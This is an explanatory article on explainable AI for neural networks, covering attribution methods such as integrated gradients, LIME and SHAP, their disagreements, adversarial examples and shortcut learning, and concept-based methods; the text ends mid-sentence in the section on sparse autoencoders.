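# Explainable AI for neural networks: making decisions readable and detecting bias and adversarial noise

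## What does it mean to explain a neural network's decision?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research into how to give people a readable account of why an AI system produced a particular output. Much of the work concerns neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples. Some older systems were easier to explain. MYCIN, a medical program of the early 1970s, diagnosed blood infections by applying rules its developers had written, and it could list the rules behind a diagnosis. A neural network has no such rules to list, yet AI systems now contribute to decisions for which people expect reasons. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives medical diagnoses, loan applications and jail sentences as examples. It also cites American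 and European laws that require information about the reasoning behind decisions, including automated ones.

### What a network computes

A small network is enough to show the difficulty. A tutorial from NumPy, a software library for numerical computing, builds one that reads handwritten digits. Each image measures 28 by 28 pixels, so 784 numbers go in, one for the brightness of each pixel. They pass to a middle, or "hidden", layer of simple units. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and puts the sum through a simple non-linear function *f*, for example one that turns negative sums into zero:

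h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄)

The result, h, is the unit's activation. A final layer combines the hidden activations in the same way to produce ten scores, one per digit, and the digit with the highest score is the network's answer. With 100 hidden units, the network has 78,400 weights in the hidden layer and 1,000 in the final layer.

A training procedure sets these weights, starting from random values. It shows the network one labelled image after another and measures how far its scores fall from the right answer. It then computes the gradient of that error, a list with one entry per weight, giving how fast the error would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly. The procedure nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the error and repeats these steps many thousands of times. One can also hold the weights fixed and take the gradient of a score with respect to the pixels. This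 gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, and both explanation methods and attacks on networks use it heavily.

Suppose the weight between pixel 400 and hidden unit 17 is 0.31. Its effect on the answer depends on the other 783 products in the same sum, on whether that sum is above zero, and on the weights between unit 17 and the ten outputs. No single weight represents a reason such as "there is a closed loop at the top of this digit". Large language models have billions or even trillions of weights. Researchers can read all of them and record every activation, but, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) puts it, "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation", and they are little help in predicting how the model will respond to a new prompt.

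The units also don't divide the work in a way that a person would recognise. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, and that most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of attempts to reverse-engineer networks, reports the same mixing in larger parts called attention heads, which a language model uses to draw on earlier words in a text. Switching a part off to see what breaks can also mislead, because researchers have seen other components take over the function of the one they disabled, which Quanta Magazine describes as "emergent self-repair".

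### Explanations, faithful and plausible

An explanation is a human-readable account of why a network gave a particular output. What counts as readable depends on the reader. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a survey of some 400 publications, defines an explainable system as one that gives details or reasons that make its functioning clear to a given audience. For example, an engineer looking for a bug and an applicant whom a bank has turned down will want different accounts of the same decision.

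Most explanations of neural networks are post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure computes them after the network has been trained. Often the procedure needs only the network's outputs for chosen inputs, not its weights. A local explanation covers one decision or a small group of them, while a global explanation describes the whole model, usually by approximating it with something simpler. For example, logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Its weights are a global explanation, and multiplying each weight by one applicant's corresponding input, such as income or debt, gives a local explanation of that applicant's result.

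Explanations also come in several forms. A feature attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to the output. When the features are pixels, the scores form a heat map over the image, called a saliency map. A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the decision ("with a slightly higher income, you would have got the loan"). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) studies highlighted input words, free-text explanations, and the chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer.

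Any of these can look right without being true of the network. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations can add a justification to each of a model's decisions. These justifications may sound good because they resemble what a person would say, but nothing ties them to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case.

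Sun treats usefulness as a third quality, separate from the other two. Jacovi and Goldberg show why with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. So a study in which explanations help people does not show that the explanations are faithful. People also cannot judge faithfulness by eye, because if they understood the model well enough to do that, they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation of a complex model, and they would rather measure faithfulness by degrees.

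Some models are simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree or a list of if-then rules. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use these models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining a network post hoc. An explanation that matched the network everywhere would be the network itself, she reasons, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful features. Her main example is a three-rule model that uses only age and number of past crimes. It predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that is widely used in the US justice system and uses more than 130 factors.

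The argument is weaker for photographs and free text, where deep networks bring major gains and readability is much harder to define, as Rudin grants for images. Jacovi and Goldberg also caution that calling a method "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking. Researchers once made that claim about attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights its input words, but later experiments cast doubt on whether those weights faithfully explain the model's decisions.

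### What people want from explanations

The name XAI owes much to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, reports that the agency formulated its programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* page states the aim as enabling users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. An explanation that only increased trust would not meet this aim, because users might then follow the system's advice even when it is wrong, which is called overreliance. Users also need enough trust to follow the advice when it is right, or they get no benefit from the system.

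Under NIST's four principles, an explainable system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs ("explanation"), and the people who receive them should be able to understand them ("meaningful"). The reasons should correctly reflect how the system produced the output ("explanation accuracy"), and the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough ("knowledge limits"). The explanation principle alone is a very low bar, since it doesn't require the reasons to be good. Explanation accuracy is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness. Phillips and colleagues distinguish it from decision accuracy, since an explanation can truthfully describe how a system reached a wrong answer. Under the knowledge-limits principle, a bird species classifier given a photograph of an apple should report that it finds no bird, and given a blurry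 photograph of a bird, it should decline to name the species.

The survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues begins with more ambitious promises, giving three reasons to make models interpretable. They write that interpretability helps people detect and correct bias in the training data, makes systems more robust by highlighting adversarial perturbations that could change a prediction, and can act as "an insurance that only meaningful variables infer the output".

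These are claims to test, and they differ in strength. A method can help with bias by catching only some cases. Insurance is much harder, because it requires that there be no problem whenever an explanation shows none. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues even write of guaranteeing that the model's reasoning rests on truthful causality, though later in the same survey they concede that a machine learning model only discovers correlations in its data, which may not be enough to reveal cause and effect. All three promises also require some degree of faithfulness, since a saliency map that looks the same whether or not a network relies on something irrelevant cannot reveal that reliance.

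Two kinds of failure motivate these promises. One is reliance on a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the real task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that seems to recognise cows but fails when the cow is on a beach. Most cows in its training photographs stood on grass, so grass had become a predictor of "cow".

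The other is the adversarial perturbation, a small change made deliberately to an input to alter the network's output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the gradient with respect to the pixels to decide which way to change each pixel in a photograph of a panda. They changed each one by roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, so the two photographs look the same to a person. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the pictures, reports that the network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

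### Three senses of a valid decision

Someone who asks whether a network's decision is valid might be asking whether it is correct, whether the network reached it using features relevant to the task, or whether it is stable, so that small changes to the input don't change it. DARPA's appropriate trust depends mainly on correctness, since the user has to know when to follow the advice. The promises about bias and meaningful variables concern the reasons for a decision, and the promise about adversarial perturbations concerns its stability. Decisions often have some of these properties without the others.

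Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to tell which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the image, and combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate. For a sick patient at a hospital with many pneumonia cases, its answer would be correct but would depend very little on the patient's lungs.

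Ordinary testing does not reveal which rule a network has learned, as Geirhos and colleagues show with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned location instead of shape. A rule based on shape, one based on location, and one that counted white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all have passed the ordinary test. Accuracy on familiar data cannot distinguish these rules, but a faithful explanation of the decision could, which is probably the best argument for wanting explanations. The location rule might also be perfectly stable under noise, since a faint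 speckle over the picture does not move a star to another corner, so we can infer little about the reasons for a decision from its stability.

Correct answers can be fragile too. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, and it erred on 1.6% of the images. They then shifted every pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, in whichever direction most reduced the model's accuracy. People can still easily read digits after changes of that size, but the model's error rate rose to 99%. Phillips and colleagues count logistic regression among the models that people can interpret directly, so being interpretable did not make the model stable here. It is harder to tell whether its original, correct answers relied on relevant features. Goodfellow and colleagues took failures of this kind as a sign that classifiers that perform very well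 on test data have not learned the concepts behind the labels.

A network can rely on relevant features and still be wrong. It might respond to a real shadow on a lung, just as a radiologist would, but the shadow might turn out to be an old scar. A decision can also be unstable without being faulty. If a lender's policy is to approve anyone who earns at least 30,000 a year, a network that has learned the policy will approve an applicant who earns exactly 30,000 and reject one who earns 29,999. Both decisions are correct under the policy and rest on the relevant feature, even though the incomes differ by only one unit.

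## How does a method score the inputs behind a decision?

Feature attribution methods all score the features of an input, but they use different definitions of importance. Some measure how fast the output would change if the feature changed slightly. Others measure how much the feature adds to the output compared with a starting point, such as a black image or an average loan applicant.

A function of two features is enough to show the difference. Let f(x) be the score that a whole network gives to an input x, and suppose that

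f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, 1) + 0.5·x₂

The score rises with x₁ until x₁ reaches 1, after which further increases in x₁ have no effect, while x₂ always adds half its value. A lender's model might behave like this if x₁ were income, x₂ were savings, and income above a ceiling did not count. For the input (2, 1), the score is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

### Gradients

The simplest attribution is the plain gradient, which gives feature i the score ∂f/∂xᵢ, the slope of the output in that feature at the given input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to draw saliency maps for image classifiers, which plot the size of the gradient of one class's score at every pixel. In a colour image, each pixel has three gradients, and the map shows the size of the largest. The method takes very little compute because it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

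At (2, 1), the gradient of f is (0, 0.5). Income gets a score of zero because a slight change to an income of 2 does not change the output. This score is correct as a measure of sensitivity, but it explains the output of 1.5 poorly, since reducing income to zero would lower the output to 0.5. Researchers call this problem saturation, and it can arise wherever a network's output flattens out. One common variant multiplies each feature's gradient by its value to estimate its contribution. This works perfectly for a weighted sum, but here it gives (0, 0.5) again because the gradient for income is zero.

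*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, explains that gradients in deep networks also tend to vary erratically between neighbouring inputs. SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradients over many copies of the input, each with random noise added. This takes one forward and one backward pass per copy. The maps look cleaner, but the averaging fixes saturation only if the noise is large enough to reach the part of the function that slopes. In the lending example, the noise would have to push some of the incomes from 2 to below 1.

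### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by measuring the gradient at many points instead of one. Their method, integrated gradients, needs a baseline x′, an input that represents the absence of any signal. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each feature's average by the distance that the feature has travelled:

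IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the points on the line in the example are (2α, α). The slope in x₁ is 1 over the first half of the line, where x₁ is below 1, and 0 over the second half, so it averages 0.5. Since x₁ changes by 2, its attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The slope in x₂ is 0.5 throughout and x₂ changes by 1, so its attribution is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

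The two attributions add up to 1.5, which is exactly f(2, 1) − f(0, 0). This property, called completeness, holds for any function smooth enough to integrate. In each tiny step along the line, the output changes by the sum of every feature's slope times its movement, and adding up all the steps gives the total change. Completeness also provides a check on the computer's arithmetic, which approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right figure, and they advise using more points if it is further off. The method therefore takes tens or hundreds of times as much computation as a plain gradient, which is still manageable for most networks.

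Sundararajan and colleagues derived integrated gradients from axioms because, they write, every experimental test they could think of failed to separate a bad explanation from a misbehaving network or an artificial input. One axiom is that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score, which the plain gradient does not guarantee. Another is that two networks with the same output for every possible input must get the same attributions, whatever their internal structure. They also argued that, among methods that add up gradients along a path, only the straight line always treats interchangeable features equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims.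 It offers four new sets of axioms, each of which singles out the method within a given class. None of these results determines which baseline to use.

The method has helped find faults in networks. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, several atoms in one molecule got identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. They traced this to the network's design, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so the network could not tell those atoms apart.

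### Scores from inside the network

Two other methods make use of a network's layers. Image classifiers often contain convolutional layers, which search every part of an image for a set of learned patterns. For each pattern k, such a layer produces a feature map Aᵏ, a grid recording how strongly the pattern appears at each position. *Grad-CAM* (2016) combines the maps of the last convolutional layer into one heat map for a chosen class c:

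aₖ = average over all positions (i, j) of ∂f_c/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heatᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ aₖ·Aᵏᵢⱼ)

The weight aₖ measures how much the class score would rise, on average, if pattern k appeared more strongly. The method adds up the maps with these weights, drops negative values, and stretches the grid to the size of the image. The result shows which regions contain patterns that favour the class. The method needs only one forward and one backward pass, but the resulting map is coarse, and its values do not add up to the class score. Because of the averaging, the map can also highlight a region where a pattern counts against the class, if that pattern helps the class on average. Sarpong and Commey describe a later variant, HiResCAM, that leaves out the averaging for this reason.

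Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and hands it back through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit j passes its share Rⱼ to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed to its sum:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ · xᵢwᵢⱼ / (Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ)

This also takes a single backward pass. Variants of the rule treat small or negative contributions differently, and practitioners often use different variants at different depths of the network.

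Sundararajan and colleagues object that the scores depend on wiring that doesn't affect the output. In their example, one network computes max(0, x₁ − 1 − x₂) and the other computes max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − x₂). The two always agree for inputs that are zero or more, and at (3, 1) both output 1. In the first network, the inputs contribute 3 and −1 to the final sum, a total of 2, so the rule above gives them 1.5 and −0.5 of the output. In the second, they contribute 2 and −1, a total of 1, so their scores are 2 and −1. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. The networks differ only in when they subtract the constant 1, which seems too small a difference to justify different explanations, even if networks that work differently can deserve them.

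### A simple model fitted nearby

All the methods so far need access to the network's gradients or internal activity. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs only the network's outputs. LIME alters the input many times, records the network's output each time, and fits a simple model to the results.

For a photograph, LIME first divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes copies in which a random selection of patches is grey, and runs the network on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum, g, that predicts the network's output from a list z′ of ones and zeros, recording which patches are present in the copy z. The fit minimises

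Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

D measures distance from the original input x, so copies close to the original get more weight, and the width σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. A limit on the number of patches in g keeps the explanation short. The coefficients of g are the attributions. For text, LIME removes words instead of greying patches.

The method runs the network once for every altered copy. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a prediction by a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction by Inception, an image classifier, took around ten minutes per picture.

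"Why Should I Trust You?" also describes what LIME can miss. If a model labels every sepia-toned picture "retro", greying out patches will not reveal the reason, because the tone is everywhere. If the network's behaviour differs greatly from a weighted sum even near the input, no choice of coefficients will describe it well. LIME can detect the second problem by measuring how well the weighted sum g predicts the network's outputs on the altered copies, and it can report that figure to the user.

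### Shapley values

In some networks, features matter only in combination. Take

g(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

at the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) again standing for absence. The output is 1, but with only one of the features present it is 0. Removing either feature destroys the whole output, so a method that removed one feature at a time would give each a score of 1, for a total of 2. The plain gradient also gives (1, 1).

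Game theory has a standard way of dividing a joint result, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. It adds the features one by one, credits each with the change it brings, and averages the credit over all possible orders. If x₁ comes first, it changes nothing, and x₂ then raises the output from 0 to 1. If x₂ comes first, x₁ raises the output instead. Each feature therefore averages 0.5, and the two scores add up to the output. In the lending example, each feature adds the same amount whether or not the other is present, so the order makes no difference and the Shapley values are (1, 0.5), the same as the integrated gradients scores.

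In general, let N be the set of all d features and v(S) the output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of the set S come before feature i. The second is what i adds to S.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). On the straight line between these points, x₁ is always the smaller of the two, so integrated gradients gives it the whole output of 1. Shapley values give 0.5 to each feature, since the output stays at zero until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". Both methods give only one number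 per feature, which cannot show whether the features work independently. A model that computed 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ would get the same scores at (1, 1) as g does, although its features work independently and those of g do not.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Shapley values into wide use under the name SHAP. They define v(S) as the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. They prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of one score per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the output and the average output. A missing feature must get a score of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that feature's score must not fall.

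The exact calculation needs v for every possible set of features, which means 2ᵈ sets. Twenty features already have more than a million, and Sarpong and Commey consider the exact calculation generally infeasible beyond that. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP gets round this by fitting a weighted sum to altered copies of the input, just as LIME does, but with a different weight for a copy in which s of the d features are present:

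π = (d − 1) / [ C(d, s)·s·(d − s) ]

C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of d. Copies with nearly all or nearly none of the features present get the most weight. Fitting to every possible copy gives the exact Shapley values, but in practice a sample of copies is used to estimate them. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's weights are based on a rule of thumb, so its scores need not add up to the output. For decision trees, a faster algorithm called TreeSHAP computes the values exactly.

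### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions about people. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, define the counterfactual as the closest input that leads to a different decision. If c(x) is the network's decision about x, one looks for the smallest change v that alters it:

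minimise ‖v‖ subject to c(x + v) ≠ c(x)

Suppose the lender in the earlier example approves scores of at least 1.6. The applicant at (2, 1) scores 1.5 and is turned down. A counterfactual shows that raising savings from 1 to 1.2 would reverse the decision. Raising income would not, because income has already passed its ceiling. The integrated gradients are also true of this function, but they don't show what the applicant would need to change. An applicant who saw only that income contributed twice as much as savings might reasonably try to earn more.

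There is no formula for finding the closest input that changes a complex network's decision, so software searches for one by trial and error. A longer search takes more computation, but a search that stops early may return an input that changes the decision and miss a closer one. There is usually more than one such counterfactual. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) generated counterfactuals for a common type of model on the German Credit dataset, which describes loan applicants by 20 features. They found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. They also compared a linear regression and a random forest that had similarly low error rates on breast cancer data. They found many counterfactuals that changed only one feature for the linear regression, but none existed for the random forest.

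### Choices left to the user

Each of these methods leaves at least one decision to the person who runs it, and the result can depend heavily on that decision.

Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline, so the scores depend on which baseline is used. For the function g at (1, 1), each feature gets 0.5 if the baseline is (0, 0). If the baseline is (1, 0), x₂ gets the whole output of 1, because x₁ does not change along the line from the baseline to the input. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the product x₁·x₂, and argue that neither answer is wrong because each compares the input with a different baseline. For a loan decision, the baseline might be a person with no income or the average customer.

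For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black picture as the baseline, provided the network gives it a score near zero. But the formula multiplies by the difference between a pixel and its baseline, so a black pixel always gets a score of exactly zero. If a network recognises a black cat by its fur, the map will miss the blackest parts of the fur. Sarpong and Commey call the black baseline "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or average picture. They also cite work in which changing from a zero baseline to an average one reversed the sign of most features' scores.

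LIME's scores depend on the width σ of the neighbourhood around the input. With two features, there are four copies of the input to g, and the output is 1 for the copy with both features and 0 for the rest. If all four copies count equally, the best-fitting weighted sum gives each feature 0.5. As σ shrinks, the copy with both features missing counts less, and each score approaches 1. Narrowing the neighbourhood therefore moves LIME from the Shapley scores to the gradient scores. Sundararajan and colleagues add that a neighbourhood can be too small to extend beyond a region where the output is flat. If every altered copy in the lending example kept income above 1, LIME would give income a score of zero, as the gradient does.

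SHAP needs a rule for filling in absent features, and the choice of rule can change the scores. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and does not use x₂, but the two are always equal in the data, as when a form records the same income twice. Let the average of each be 0 and the input be (1, 1). One rule draws replacement values from the data regardless of the features present, which gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. The other rule draws only values consistent with the features present. Either feature then determines the other, so whichever is added first receives the full score of 1. SHAP averages over both orders, so each feature scores 0.5, even though the model does not use x₂.

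Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the second rule, but they approximate it by assuming that features are independent, which amounts to using the first. Kernel SHAP normally uses the first rule. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers disagree about which rule is better. The first rule tests the model on combinations of inputs that never occur in reality, such as two different values for the same income, and nobody knows whether the model's behaviour on them makes sense. The second rule can give credit to features that the model does not use.

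The scores also depend on which reference data the method draws from. Bordt and colleagues built a small example with two groups of people and explained the decision about one member of the first group. When they changed the reference data from the first group alone to everyone, almost all the credit moved from one feature to the other. Counterfactuals similarly depend on the distance measure, because someone has to decide whether an extra thousand in income is a larger change than an extra year in a job.

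### How far methods disagree in practice

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared less about the exact scores than about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the decision. One recalled a loan denial where a past bankruptcy counted towards the denial according to one method and against it according to another.

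Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP. On a neural network trained to predict COMPAS risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the first two methods did not agree strongly with the second two. This is expected from their definitions, because the first two measure slopes and the second two estimate contributions.

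Agreement also varied with the type of data. On a network that sorted news sentences by topic, most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of their 11 top words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same patches (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). For individual pixels, the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

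Researchers disagree about how worrying this is. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between methods with different baselines or different rules for absent features reflects those choices and reveals little about the model. The high agreement between LIME and Kernel SHAP on patches fits that view. Bordt and colleagues had already accepted that the methods measure different things, but they see this as the problem, because whoever supplies the explanation can pick the method. When they ran four methods on one person's income prediction, with 12 features, one of the SHAP methods gave a large score to the first feature, while a counterfactual-based method gave its largest score to the ninth. Practitioners also seem to have little to guide them. Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen of them pairs of conflicting explanations, and 86% of the responses either relied on an arbitrary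 rule, such as a favourite method, or admitted not knowing what to do.

One remedy is to test the methods on problems where the correct scores are known. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, did this with three artificial tasks, each with 20 features, of which only five or six affected the label. The label depended on weighted sums in one task, on a few non-linear terms in another, and mainly on products of features in the third. Katakam compared four established methods with a new one, AGOP-IxG, which keeps only the gradient directions that recur across the training data and then multiplies the filtered gradient by the input's distance from the average. The table gives each method's rank correlation with the correct scores and its running time per task.

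| Method | Weighted sums | Non-linear terms | Products | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.02–0.10 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 | about 33 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 | about 15 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | about 2 |
| Gradient × input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.01 |

The new method leads on this measure but not on every other one. LIME, which fits a weighted sum, was best at picking out the relevant features in the weighted-sum task but came last on the other two tasks. Katakam also used two real datasets to test the methods, removing the features that each ranked highest, retraining the network, and measuring how far its accuracy fell. The methods differed very little on this test. Integrated gradients came first on one dataset and LIME on the other, while AGOP-IxG came last on the first and third on the second.

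The artificial tasks are not a fully neutral test. For the two harder ones, Katakam computed the "correct" scores by applying gradient times input to the formula behind the labels. Gradient times input is one of the competing definitions, and the new method builds on it. These scores also describe the formula rather than the network. In the task with products, every method gave at least 40% of its total score to features that had no effect on the label. Some of that may be justified, because the networks had reached 100% accuracy on training data whose labels contained random noise. They had probably memorised some of the noise, perhaps using those same features, and if so, a faithful explanation should give them some of the score.

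## Can a network's internal features or its own words serve as an explanation?

A feature attribution shows which parts of an input affected the output, but not how the network interpreted them. If a network labels a photograph "doctor" and the saliency map highlights the person in it, the network might have responded to a white coat, a stethoscope, or the person being a man. The map could look the same in all three cases. A high score for the word "bank" doesn't show whether a language model took it to mean a lender or a riverside. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, argues that people want to know whether a concept mattered, such as the person being a woman, and which of several concepts mattered more. Researchers have looked for answers in the network's internal activity and, for language models, in what the model writes.

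### Concepts that people choose

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which measures whether a concept such as "striped" influences a class such as "zebra". The user collects pictures that show the concept and a set of random pictures. The method records the network's activations in one layer for each picture, which becomes a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A linear classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of points. The concept activation vector, v, is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped pictures.

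For a picture x, let a be its activations in that layer and h(a) the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from them. The sensitivity of the score to the concept is

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

S is the slope of the zebra score as the activations move in the "striped" direction, v. In a layer of two units, with a gradient of (2, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), S is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a slightly more striped picture would get a higher zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S is positive.

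Even a random collection of pictures gives a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. "Dotted" got a high score for zebras in one layer but failed this check, while "striped" passed.

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on a problem where they knew roughly what the right answer was. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption at the bottom. In one training set the caption always named the object, and in the others a random word replaced it some or all of the time. They then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to see whether it relied on the picture or the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. They also showed 50 people saliency maps from two of the networks, made with integrated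 gradients and SmoothGrad. The participants correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The comparison favours TCAV somewhat, because the method was given "picture" and "caption" as its two concepts, while the participants had to judge from coloured pixels.

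TCAV helped explain an error in a network that graded diabetic eye disease. The network often rated mild cases as moderate. For the mild grade, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. The doctor who advised the team said she would want to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight.

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has collected pictures of. Its score describes a whole class rather than a single decision. A concept that slightly affects the network's output for every zebra picture scores as high as one that strongly affects it for all of them. TCAV also has the same problem with saturation as the plain gradient.

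Concept bottleneck models build the concepts into the network. One part of the model predicts whether each concept, such as a hooked beak, is present in the input, and a final layer computes the class from a weighted sum of those predictions. A concept's exact contribution to the class is its score times its weight. The original models, from 2020, needed training pictures with concept labels, so later researchers asked language models to propose the concepts. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found that the concepts language models proposed for skin lesions often included things no photograph can show, such as "warm to the touch".

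A more serious problem is leakage, in which a concept's score contains information that its name does not describe. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts in one earlier system with random words, the system still classified birds about as accurately as an ordinary network, using only one or two "concepts" per prediction. It had labelled each concept only in pictures of the classes assigned to that concept, so learning the concept was nearly the same as learning the class. An explanation from such a model can be short, readable and arithmetically exact even though its words are meaningless.

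### Features found inside the network

Another option is to take the concepts from the network itself. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so they are poor candidates for concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more concepts than they have units by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. For example, two units could hold three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart, with little confusion as long as only one concept is present at a time.

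A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions. It takes a layer's activations a, computes a longer list of feature strengths h, and rebuilds the activations from that list:

h = max(0, W(a − b) + c)

â = Vh + b

Training adjusts the weights W and V and the constants b and c to minimise the average, over many inputs, of

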